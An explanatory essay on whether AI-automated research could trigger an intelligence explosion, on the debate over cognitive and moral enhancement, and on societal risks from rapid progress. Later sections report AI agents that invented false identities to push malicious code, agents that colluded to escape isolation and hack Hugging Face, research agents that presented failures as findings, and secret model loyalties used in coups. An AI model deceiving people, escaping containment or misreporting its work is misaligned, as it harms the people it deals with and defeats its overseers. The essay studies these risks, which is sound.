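Training a leading model can take three months or more, and researchers can't use the new model until it is trained, however many of them there are. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time from one AI system to the improved one it helps to build. His growth equation leaves this out because it treats improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next.

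This omission changes the result. Suppose an AI starts with a capability of 1, and in each six-month turn it adds the square of its current capability. The continuous version of this rule has an exponent of 2 and reaches infinity after just six months. If the AI has to finish each turn before it can use the improvement, its capability goes as follows:

- after 6 months, 1 + 1 = 2
- after 12 months, 2 + 4 = 6
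- after 18 months, 6 + 36 = 42
- after 24 months, 42 + 1,764 = 1,806
- after 30 months, more than 3 million

The number grows enormously, but it is finite at every date. Ord proves that this holds for any rule that adds a finite amount in each turn, as long as the turns can't become shorter than some minimum. The number could reach infinity in finite time only if the turns shrank towards zero fast enough for their total length to stay finite. In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined computers that did the research needed to double their own speed. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, so after four years there would have been infinitely many doublings.

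Companies can shorten some rounds of improvement by training an existing model further instead of starting again, or by finding ways to train a new one faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers AI systems that keep reducing their own training time. Ord thinks training time would eventually reach a minimum. An AI can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but it would probably soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stayed the same. Designing new chipmaking machines, by contrast, can take decades.

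His correction makes the forecast of a tenfold pace in 17 months look less likely. By the end of that period, software quality would have to double about every two weeks. A company that still needed three months to train a model would have to get more than six doublings, roughly a hundredfold improvement, from a single run. Otherwise, it would have to improve mostly through shorter loops, and nobody knows how much progress those can produce.

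Ord thinks progress might accelerate while the generation time falls, continue at a much faster exponential rate once that time stops falling, and later level off as the AI approaches some limit. He does not find this very reassuring, because even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, it would produce a decade of progress every year.

### Where the loop stood in 2026

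AI companies were handing a large amount of research work to AI by 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, compared with a few per cent in January 2025. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of its research AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues, who include Anthropic and OpenAI staff, report that this share rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August.

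The rise is very steep, but the index measures how much of the work AI does, not how fast AI improves. If AI takes over the easiest quarter of the work and people then wait for chips, the index rises while progress hardly changes. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. The figures are therefore good evidence for the first step of the loop, in which AI does some of the research, but weak evidence for the second step.

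In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could do a whole research project. They found two teams with unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each paper's central question to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional computing power for experiments, and internet access. One or two of the original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any conference submission.

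The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, except with a bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about their expectations before the test, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, so even specialists had underestimated the agents' engineering ability.

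The agents' judgement was much worse. One planned to spend 42 hours exploring different approaches but settled on one after five hours. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped those ideas when the results were poor, and presented the failures as findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

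Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the results do not look close enough for different reviewers to have reversed them. A more important limitation, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody outside the companies knows how much progress depends on this kind of open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving things that a computer can measure, AI might speed it up a great deal without being able to write a good paper. Agents have already beaten human experts several times on tasks with a clear numerical score.

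If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, companies could use their verdicts to train the agents to do better research. Kirgis and colleagues could not establish whether the reviewers can do this, because both papers in the test were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right each time.

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. By this they mean that AI progress would keep accelerating even if the company hired nobody and bought no more chips. They multiply three numbers:

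- how much research effort improves the efficiency of algorithms
- how much more capable AI adds to research effort
- how much more efficient algorithms add to AI's capabilities

Each number is the percentage rise in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent rise in another. The loop sustains itself if the product of these numbers is above 1. With made-up values of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.86 and the acceleration fades.

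They then made a rough estimate with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. The loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimated the actual gain from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and put it at around 9 per cent per point since AI agents that write code arrived. So the loop was not self-sustaining, though the gain had been increasing.

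Both percentages are very uncertain. Estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve overall range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year, and companies do not publish how much computing power they use to run their AI researchers. Engineers may also misjudge how much AI helps them. The trend towards the threshold is more informative than the exact gap. Chan and colleagues say newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, which is plausible, but the gain started from a low level and could level off before reaching 15 per cent.

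### The case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that people who predict an intelligence explosion assume sustained, very fast growth without giving enough evidence for it. He pointed to diminishing returns, bottlenecks and physical limits. He also noted that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear gains in performance, for example at chess.

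The example of chess is weaker than it seems. A player's rating rises by a fixed number of points each time their odds of beating a given opponent multiply by a fixed amount. As Ord observes, chess programs have therefore improved roughly linearly in rating points and exponentially in their odds of winning. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence. This undermines the claim that progress has been merely linear, and equally the practice of treating an exponential curve on some chosen scale as a sign of an explosion.

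Thorstad's other objections are harder to dismiss. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, since computing has physical limits, and argue only that a great deal could happen first. The estimates of r were an attempt to supply the evidence Thorstad found missing. But the central estimates above 1 ignore the need for computing power, and the simplest correction for it puts them all below 1. These numbers alone give a doubter little reason to change their mind. The rapid automation of research since 2025 is a better reason, because it makes the first step of the loop much less speculative than when Thorstad wrote.

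In *State of play of AI progress*, an essay in Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to get better at many tasks rather than vastly superhuman at a few. AI would become reliable at jobs it could do only 1 to 5 per cent of the time, and much of software development would remain subject to the same constraints. This fits the NeurIPS test quite well, since the agents there were reliable at engineering but poor at science. Lambert's view would be less convincing if the next generation of agents also showed good judgement about which experiments to run.

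Cunningham and colleagues consider the opposite possibility, that progress accelerates in only a few abilities. AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the results quickly. It might improve much more slowly at running a business or treating patients. The loop would still speed up, since it needs only the abilities used in AI research, but the effects would reach most of the economy later.

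Measurements made now may not settle the question. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* argues that experiments in the next year or two will probably study AI that can't yet do the whole job of AI research. Because people still have to do the rest, such systems will show diminishing returns even if a system that could do the whole job would not. Ord similarly argues from the mathematics that growth measured over a short period can neither confirm nor rule out a later explosion. He would still count strong feedback as some evidence for one, and would watch how quickly the time between AI generations is falling.

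## Would smarter people make the world safer or more dangerous?

Smarter people would speed up science, as automated researchers would, though over decades rather than months. Other people could then use their discoveries, including people who want to kill. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that making people more intelligent, which philosophers call cognitive enhancement, is therefore dangerous unless people also become morally better. The bioethicist John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their five claims before attacking most of them. They run roughly as follows:

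1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. As science advances, small groups and even single people gain the means to harm millions, for example with biological weapons. Cognitive enhancement would speed this up.
3. In a population of billions, a few people will want to use those means unless nearly everyone becomes morally better.
4. Moral improvement on that scale is not possible now and probably won't be soon.
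5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the danger until moral improvement catches up.

Persson and Savulescu call the worst case ultimate harm, an event that makes worthwhile life on Earth permanently impossible. The Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* quotes their 2008 view that perhaps no single person could yet cause such an event, but that ordinary education and research might soon make it possible.

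The words "in one respect" leave room for science to do more good than harm overall. But in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) say they have become more pessimistic. They suspect that technological progress has been for the worse overall since weapons that could end life on Earth were developed, and will remain so until people can handle such weapons responsibly.

### Is destroying easier than protecting?

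On any given day, anyone with a car could drive into a crowd and kill several people, but hardly anyone gets the chance to save as many. Harris calls the claim that harming is easier than saving "manifestly absurd". He points out that in December 2009 a passenger named Jasper Schuringa took moments to stop a man from blowing up an airliner with 290 people on board. Vaccination has saved millions of people from smallpox, which killed more people than the world wars combined.

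Persson and Savulescu reply that Schuringa could save those lives only because someone else had put them in danger in front of him. The campaign to eradicate smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, while attackers who released a modified virus at the major airports could start a global epidemic much sooner. They compare a human life to a house of cards, which needs all or most of its cards to stand but falls when someone removes one. Nobody could guarantee that worthwhile life will continue for ever, though someone might make it permanently impossible.

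They have the stronger argument about opportunities. But the danger to the world depends more on how many serious attacks succeed than on how many chances an ordinary person gets to do harm. Defenders can prepare for years before an attack, and a vaccine or a locked laboratory may stop many attackers.

### How small chances add up

Persson and Savulescu expected that "perhaps millions" of people would gain the power to destroy life on Earth this century, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism. No one knows how likely each of them would be to use it. Suppose a million people have the means, and each has a one in 100 million chance of using them in any year. If everyone on Earth had the same inclination, about 80 people a year would try.

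The yearly risk is a million divided by 100 million, or about 1 per cent. The chance of getting through a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. The risk over a century is therefore about 63 per cent, even though almost none of the million people would ever do anything wrong.

Enhancement could change this result by enlarging the group, if more people became able to make such a weapon or better science made it easier to build. It could also improve defence, since smarter scientists would develop vaccines and detectors faster.

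| What changes | Yearly risk | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 63% |
| Twice as many people have the means | 2% | 87% |
| Seven times as many | 7% | over 99.9% |
| Defences stop 90% of attacks | 0.1% | 10% |
| Twice as many people, 90% stopped | 0.2% | 18% |
| Seven times as many people, 90% stopped | 0.7% | 50% |
| Seven times as many people, 99% stopped | 0.07% | 7% |

The rows with a sevenfold increase describe a weapon that only people with an IQ above 145 could make, because the number of such people would grow roughly sevenfold if the average IQ rose by ten points. If defences already stopped 90 per cent of attacks, they would have to stop 98.6 per cent to cancel out a sevenfold increase in attackers.

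These figures are not a forecast, because nobody knows each person's yearly chance. If it were one in 10 billion, the risk over a century would be only 1 per cent. The calculation also treats the million people as independent and the yearly risk as constant, although a failed attack would probably lead governments to tighten controls. Still, it shows that knowing only a tiny minority would do it is not very reassuring when the group is large and one success is enough.

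### A treatment for bad motives

Persson and Savulescu's remedy is moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or other biological treatments to make people more altruistic and fair. They argue that people evolved to care about those close to them in small groups, and that moral education has achieved little compared with technology since the time of Confucius, Buddha and Socrates. People often know what is right and fail to do it, so more teaching would not be enough. Identical twins resemble each other in their sense of fairness, which Persson and Savulescu take as evidence that biology influences it and that biological treatments could too.

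The possible treatments discussed so far are modest. Carter and Gordon's *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* mentions oxytocin, a hormone that researchers have linked with trust, and propranolol, a heart drug that reduced unconscious racial bias in one study. These effects fall far short of changing the mind of someone who wants to release a plague. Persson and Savulescu admitted in 2008 that biological treatment could influence moral dispositions "only to a very small extent", and in 2011 that effective methods might come too late.

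They also thought that a safe and effective treatment should be compulsory. It would almost have to be, because the most dangerous people are unlikely to volunteer. Suppose a perfect treatment reached 99 per cent of the million people who have the means to attack. The yearly risk would fall from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent if the 10,000 people it missed were typical, but it would not fall at all if they included everyone who would ever attack.

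People would also have to design and run the programme. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement wont work for the very reason it is claimed to* (2014) argues that if people are as morally flawed as Persson and Savulescu believe, any policies people design to improve morality will be flawed too. This objection is not fatal, because societies do manage to write laws that are better than the average citizen's behaviour. But a mistake in a compulsory treatment for the whole world would be unusually dangerous.

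Moral enhancement would also do little to prevent accidents. Harris repeats the astronomer Martin Rees's remark that a global village will have its global village idiots. If half of the 1 per cent yearly risk came from incompetence, a treatment that removed all malice would still leave a 39 per cent risk over a century. Persson and Savulescu accept this, and say they claimed only that moral enhancement was necessary, not sufficient.

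### Halting science would halt the remedy

Biological moral enhancement needs a great deal of new science. In *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), Elizabeth Fenton concludes that Persson and Savulescu's argument therefore leads to a dilemma, because more research could help a few people destroy everyone, while less research would give up the treatment that is supposed to stop them. She also thinks they undervalue further scientific progress, which they compared to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain. Fenton replies that the gain may be small for people who are already healthy and rich, but not for someone with a serious disease or a failed crop. Smarter scientists might also find an answer to climate change, in which case refusing enhancement could itself endanger humanity.

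Persson and Savulescu responded that even a slight risk of a major catastrophe deserves special weight. That seems reasonable, but the same weight applies to natural pandemics and asteroid impacts, which faster science might prevent. Harris adds that people die every day from causes that earlier discoveries would have prevented.

Persson and Savulescu deny that they ever asked science to wait. They say scientists could pursue both cognitive and moral enhancement, and direct some of the added brainpower towards moral treatments. This avoids the contradiction but makes their proposal less protective, because if cognitive enhancement goes ahead before there is a working moral treatment, the world goes through the period they warned about.

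Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, propose giving cognitive enhancement first to the researchers who are trying to develop moral enhancement. Once a safe moral treatment existed, other people could have cognitive enhancement if they also accepted the moral treatment. Few people would be enhanced in the meantime, so the risk from enhanced individuals should stay small. But the researchers' discoveries would spread, and a dictator could use precise knowledge of how to make brains more trusting or less aggressive. The plan also requires a method that works on adults, and the most advanced methods work only on embryos.

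### Can anyone enhance thinking without morals?

Carter and Gordon deny that cognitive and moral enhancement are separate aims. They give the example of Derek, who memorises sports statistics until he can no longer manage his friendships or daily decisions. Derek knows more, but his thinking has not improved in any sense worth wanting, because he lacks wisdom. Most philosophers who write about wisdom hold that it is incompatible with wickedness, so a treatment that really improved someone's thinking would have to improve them morally as well. Moral enhancement also requires cognitive change. Many philosophers think that emotions such as gratitude and anger contain judgements, so a treatment could not make a person's emotions more just without changing their judgements.

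The argument depends on calling something cognitive enhancement only if it aims at wisdom. Companies that select embryos use scores based on intelligence tests and schooling, and nobody has a comparable score for wisdom. If the children turn out better at biochemistry but no wiser, the danger that Persson and Savulescu describe remains, whatever we call the method. Only evidence can show whether intelligence and good judgement tend to go together.

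Carter and Gordon's practical advice doesn't depend on the definition. For each proposed treatment, they would ask how well it works, whether it would lead people to treat each other better or worse, and whether it would make destructive technology more likely. These questions are more useful than asking whether a memory drug is "cognitive" or "moral".

### Freedom to do wrong

Harris's deepest objection is that moral enhancement would take away people's freedom to do wrong. He quotes *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". If a treatment made it impossible for people to do wrong, Harris argues, doing right would no longer be a choice or a virtue. He also doubts that any drug could remove only bad emotions. People who felt no strong aversion to a torturer, for example, would be morally worse.

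Persson and Savulescu reply that treatment would not reduce a person's freedom, whether or not causes fully determine our choices. If they do, and we are free anyway, treatment only changes which choices those causes produce. If we are free because nothing fully determines our choices, then no treatment could fully determine them either. The treated person would resemble someone who is already kind and finds murder unthinkable, and we do not usually call such a person unfree.

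This works for a treatment that acts on motives, but less well for direct control of behaviour. Persson and Savulescu also imagined a "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents the ones that would lead to atrocities. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they argue that it would leave people a great deal of freedom and that protecting victims justifies taking away the rest. Harris objects in *Moral Blindness* (2016) that nothing can count as moral enhancement if it prevents people from choosing to try to be good. He may be right that the machine shouldn't be called moral enhancement. But stopping a bomber doesn't make him a better person either, and few people think the police should let him carry on so that he can choose to be good.

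Harris said in 2010 that he would not give up freedom for survival. That view is a reason to reject compulsory treatment however high the risk is, but it is not a reason to think the risk is low.

The two sides have since moved somewhat closer. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, give more attention to harm people cause by mistake, or as a side effect of helping themselves and their families. They still call for moral enhancement but now add "perhaps also cognitive enhancement", to help people better predict the consequences of their actions. Harris had made a similar case for intelligence fourteen years earlier.

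### Which work would speed up most?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, agrees that harming is easier than helping but draws the opposite conclusion. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), written under the name tsvibt, he argues that good outcomes take more knowledge than bad ones, so added brainpower should help people seeking good outcomes more than those seeking bad ones. For example, anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how deep, and what to do afterwards. Likewise, it is easier to make a pile of nuclear fuel melt down than to get electricity from it.

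His main concern is that a powerful AI system will kill everyone. He thinks people have to make the first such system safe without learning from a failed attempt, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. That calls for foresight, which he expects smarter people to have more of. He also gives several social reasons for optimism:

- If many brilliant people were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to gamble on AI to do it.
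- If everyone had access to enhancement, the majority would become better at restraining a reckless minority.
- Smarter AI researchers would find it harder to ignore the danger in their own work, especially if most of the brightest people they knew were warning them about it.

Benson-Tilsen has also set out the case against his own view, including arguments he does not believe. The most important is that intelligence helps most where progress depends on difficult new ideas. The search for new kinds of AI depends on such ideas, and small groups can do some of it on ordinary computers, where regulators would struggle to find it. Regulation and changes in people's values may depend less on ideas. Even when a government knows which law it wants, it still has to persuade voters, negotiate with other countries and train inspectors, and a smarter population may not do these things much faster.

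Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous AI is 30 years away at the current pace and that an international agreement to control it would take 25 years, so the agreement would arrive in time. If smarter people made AI research 50 per cent faster but negotiations only 10 per cent faster, the AI would arrive after 20 years and the agreement after nearly 23.

Research on making AI safe also depends on difficult ideas, so it should speed up too, but this may not be enough. If it needs 36 years at the current pace and becomes 50 per cent faster, it will take 24 years and still finish after the dangerous AI. To finish first, it would need to speed up more than the rest of AI research. Benson-Tilsen's own list of counter-arguments includes reasons to expect it to speed up less. Safety research is harder to divide among many people, gives researchers less feedback on their progress, and may depend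 more on abilities that IQ tests measure poorly. Money and prestige also draw clever people towards building more powerful AI.

Benson-Tilsen replies that these are difficult problems too, and that if society directs its brightest people into dangerous work or rewards the wrong values, working out how to change this will take brainpower. This is true in the long run, but newly enhanced people would enter the job market as it is, and many would take the best-paid and most interesting jobs before anyone had worked out how to change the incentives. He also suspects some critics of insincerity, because people who believe that society turns intelligence to bad ends ought to be working to fix society. But critics can be right about a danger without devoting their lives to it.

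### If more is bad, would less be good?

In 2006 Bostrom and Ord proposed the "reversal test" for people who oppose raising some quantity, such as intelligence. These opponents have to say whether lowering it would be good. If they think it wouldn't, they must believe that the present level is about the best possible, and they should explain why. If they can't, they may be biased towards leaving things as they are.

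Benson-Tilsen applies it to existential risk, arguing that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk and that the current level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the safest, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk. He admits that this is not a real proof. Fenton similarly says that Persson and Savulescu's argument implies an optimum level of intelligence, above which more intelligence is harmful.

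One explanation for such an optimum is that societies have adapted to people's current intelligence. Laws, schools, examinations and security systems are all designed for roughly the present range of abilities. A rise or a fall would disturb these arrangements, so either could be harmful even if there was nothing special about the current level before societies adapted to it.

Bostrom and Ord anticipated this answer and devised a second test. In it, a poison in the water supply is going to damage everyone's brain slightly, and a treatment can raise intelligence by just enough to compensate. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later the poison disappears, so everyone is about to become more intelligent than people used to be. Anyone who would refuse to damage their own brain to stay at the old level seems to accept that the gain is worth the disruption.

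The adaptation argument is also a much stronger objection to a fast rise in intelligence than to a slow one. Institutions coped with the Flynn effect, the slow rise in IQ test scores, though intelligence itself probably rose less than the scores did. If enhancement took several generations to spread, schools and courts could adjust again. Adjusting would be harder if a small group gained 30 IQ points in one generation.

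Persson and Savulescu could give a different answer to the test. Making people less intelligent would not remove existing nuclear weapons, but it would leave less able people in charge of them. More intelligence might add new weapons. Someone can therefore expect harm from a change in either direction without being biased towards the present. The reversal test is good for identifying people who have never thought about the alternative, but it doesn't show which of these effects is largest.

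### Does it help to get through the danger sooner?

Faster progress can shorten a dangerous period but also make its end more dangerous. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of risk. A state risk builds up for as long as a dangerous situation lasts, like the risk of an asteroid strike for a planet with no defence against one. A transition risk, which he calls a step risk, comes from making a particular change and ends when the change is complete. Moving faster reduces state risks but may not reduce transition risks. In Bostrom's example, running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger.

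Suppose that each year people have a 0.2 per cent chance of destroying civilisation through war or an engineered disease, until a safe superintelligence removes that danger. Suppose also that superintelligence will arrive in 60 years at the current pace, and that introducing it carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. Smarter researchers could bring its arrival forward by 20 years. The total in the table is the chance of a catastrophe before or during the transition.

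| | Risk while waiting | Risk of the transition | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 11% | 10% | 20% |
| 40 years, equally careful | 8% | 10% | 17% |
| 40 years, hurried | 8% | 20% | 26% |
| 40 years, better prepared | 8% | 5% | 12% |

With these numbers, faster progress is worthwhile if the risk of the transition is below about 13.5 per cent. The last row, where smarter people use the shorter time better, matches Benson-Tilsen's hopes. The row above it matches the arguments he collected against enhancement.

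A higher yearly risk makes speed more attractive. If that risk were 1 per cent, as in the example of a million people with the means to cause ultimate harm, it would be worth arriving 20 years early even if the risk of the transition rose from 10 to 26 per cent. But Persson and Savulescu argue that enhancement could also raise the yearly risk. If enhancement doubled the number of people with the means and defence did not improve, the yearly risk would be 2 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would then be 55 per cent over the 40-year wait, compared with 45 per cent over the original 60 years.

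## Could AI progress outrun society's ability to respond?

If AI speeds up science, institutions will have much less time to adapt than if people slowly became smarter. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue that human decision-making would struggle to keep up, though they don't claim that fast progress would be worse overall than slow progress.

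### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening within ten years. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

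If technology advanced ten times as fast, people still couldn't think or negotiate ten times as fast, and elections would still be held every few years. Because this differs from simply speeding up history, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest another comparison, in which technology advances at its usual speed but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

If progress were ten times faster than today, a rule that takes two years to pass would arrive after twenty years' worth of progress at today's pace. It would be like applying a rule in 2026 that was drafted for the technology of 2006, before the first iPhone. Something similar can happen even at today's pace. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose AI before the Act came into force in August 2024. At the tenfold pace,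 the 39 months between the proposal and the Act coming into force would have contained more than 32 years of progress.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, provided that companies keep expanding AI and governments don't agree to slow it down. Their argument goes as follows:

1. The research effort of people grows by about 4 per cent a year.
2. The research effort available from AI grows about 25-fold a year. Running an AI of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year, and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run it on.
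3. Once AI does as much research as people do, the total will therefore grow far faster than before.
4. Ideas get harder to find, so a century of progress in ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments.
5. Even if AI's research effort grew only fivefold a year after matching that of people, it would grow about ten-million-fold in ten years.

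The last figure is a thousand times what they think is needed, and it doesn't depend on the feedback loop in which AI improves itself. The weakest part of the argument is the allowance for experiments. If a drug trial takes five years, a million extra researchers can choose a better drug to test, but they still have to wait five years for the result. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and expect faster progress in mathematics, computing and simulation-based research to raise the average. But a century of progress in mathematics would strain a parliament much less than a century of progress in weapons. Chan and colleagues also warn that economists have tested models of this kind only against growth of a few per cent a year.

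### Which problems can't wait for better AI?

MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree with the view that only alignment, meaning making an AI pursue the goals people intend, matters. Some people who expect superintelligence hold this view because they think that if alignment fails, humanity loses control and nothing else matters, and that an aligned AI can solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse list a range of "grand challenges", developments that could greatly change the value of present and future life depending on how people handle them. The table gives their main reasons for leaving a challenge to a later, aligned AI or dealing with it sooner.

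| Challenge | Example | Can it wait for aligned superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | An AI with the wrong goals escapes control | No, because people have to solve this first |
| Human seizure of power | A leader uses an automated army | No, because the winner would control the later AI too |
| Destructive weapons | Engineered viruses or swarms of tiny drones | Mostly no, because they could arrive first |
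| Damage to public reasoning | AI that persuades people of falsehoods | Mostly no, for the same reason |
| Ownership of space | One country claims the Solar System's resources | Partly, but early treaties may last for decades |
| Digital minds | AI systems that might deserve rights | Partly, but early laws may be hard to change |
| Nanotechnology | Machines that build objects atom by atom | Mostly yes, because it will probably come late |

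Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the resulting wealth to a one in five chance of all of it. Both could therefore gain from promising to share before the race ends, but the winner would have no reason to make that promise afterwards.

These answers depend on the order in which technologies arrive, which nobody can predict with confidence. If nanotechnology came early, for example, it would belong with the other weapons. This uncertainty is a reason to prepare for more than one order, though governments can't prepare equally for everything.

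### Threats that spread faster than defences

Chan and colleagues describe three ways an intelligence explosion could cause harm. Threats could grow faster than defences, people could lose oversight of AI research, and a few people or countries could escape the usual checks on their power.

They illustrate the mismatch between threats and defences with viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads from person to person, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and inject it into each recipient. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine about two days after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved about two days of those eleven months.

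Attackers also have practical work to do, because they must grow the virus and release it. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend preparing for such an attack with stockpiles of protective equipment, systems for detecting new diseases, and ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air. These would work against many viruses, including ones nobody has designed yet, but governments have to pay for them in advance.

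Computer security is different because attackers and defenders both work mostly with software. An AI that finds a flaw in a program can help a criminal exploit it or the developer fix it, and the developer can distribute the fix worldwide in minutes. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that growing investment by both sides can favor attackers at first and defenders later.

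Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders use equally good AI to search for them at random. The attackers benefit only from flaws the defenders have missed.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attackers know, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | 1 |

On these assumptions, better AI makes the program less safe for a while and then much safer. But defenders also have to install their patches. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that the WannaCry attack exploited two months later, but many British hospitals had not installed it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that slow organisations can hold back defenders even in computer security.

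AI can also attack the people who maintain software. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, the UK's AI Security Institute revealed in August 2026 that an Anthropic agent had invented false identities during a test and tried to persuade a real software developer to approve malicious code. The test was unusually permissive and caused no known harm. But a manufacturer can't use a software update to remove a developer's willingness to trust a plausible stranger.

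### Losing oversight of the research

As AI takes over more research, people have fewer chances to notice mistakes, and they may later lose the expertise to recognise them. If a company's AI produced ten times as much work but the number of human reviewers stayed the same, the share they could check would fall to a tenth of what it was. The company could use other AI systems to do the checking, but it would need to know that those systems were reliable. Chan and colleagues call this an unsolved problem. They also claim that recent AI systems have become harder to oversee, citing OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra.

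An AI with the wrong goals could pass them on to the next system it helped to train, or escape the computers its makers tried to confine it to. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents were supposed to do a hacking test separately and in isolation. Instead, they worked together to gain internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is much better evidence that a leading company could fail to contain its agents than that AI systems seek power, because OpenAI had given the agents a hacking task. Chan and colleagues worry that after such an escape, more capable systems could keep running on other people's computers, where their makers could not simply switch them off.

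### Fewer people needed to seize power

Laws, rival companies and opposing armies restrain the powerful only as long as nobody can plan and act far better than everyone else. Chan and colleagues fear that an intelligence explosion could give one country or company such an advantage. They cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available AI models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If progress were ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. A country that expected a rival to gain such a lead might threaten or attack that rival first.

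A similar advantage could help someone take over their own country. Coups usually need the cooperation of many people, any of whom can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to seize power, but an elite security unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

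- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys orders from the top, including illegal ones.
- Someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which later models might inherit if the earlier ones helped to build them.
- A small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan strategy, hack opponents or develop weapons.

Their proposed remedies include AI that refuses to help with coups, independent checks for secret loyalties, and giving several parts of government access to the best AI at the same time. These would make AI another obstacle to a coup, as disobedient soldiers are now. But an AI that refused too readily could also stop an elected government from dealing with a real rebellion.

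AI companies already use their new models internally before releasing them, so one of the conditions for the third method exists at least briefly with each new model. The other two methods would require armies and ministries to hand over far more work to AI than they have so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to be able to seize power with AI before AI could do so alone, because a president or general starts with troops, money and legal authority. That seems right, and it means that solving alignment could make a coup easier by giving plotters more reliable AI.

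### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control slowly, without a coup or an AI escape to alarm anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that markets and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Voters and customers influence institutions on purpose, while workers, taxpayers and soldiers also do so without trying. A government that needs educated workers pays for schools, and one that needs willing soldiers avoids provoking a revolt.

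AI could weaken this influence as follows:

1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at one job after another, and companies that keep human workers lose business to those that don't.
2. Wages, which now make up about 60 per cent of American national income, shrink. People have less to spend, so companies have less reason to produce what they want.
3. Governments collect more of their taxes from AI businesses and have less to gain from a healthy and educated population.
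4. AI also takes over police and military work, so governments have less to fear from strikes and protests.
5. The businesses that benefit use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

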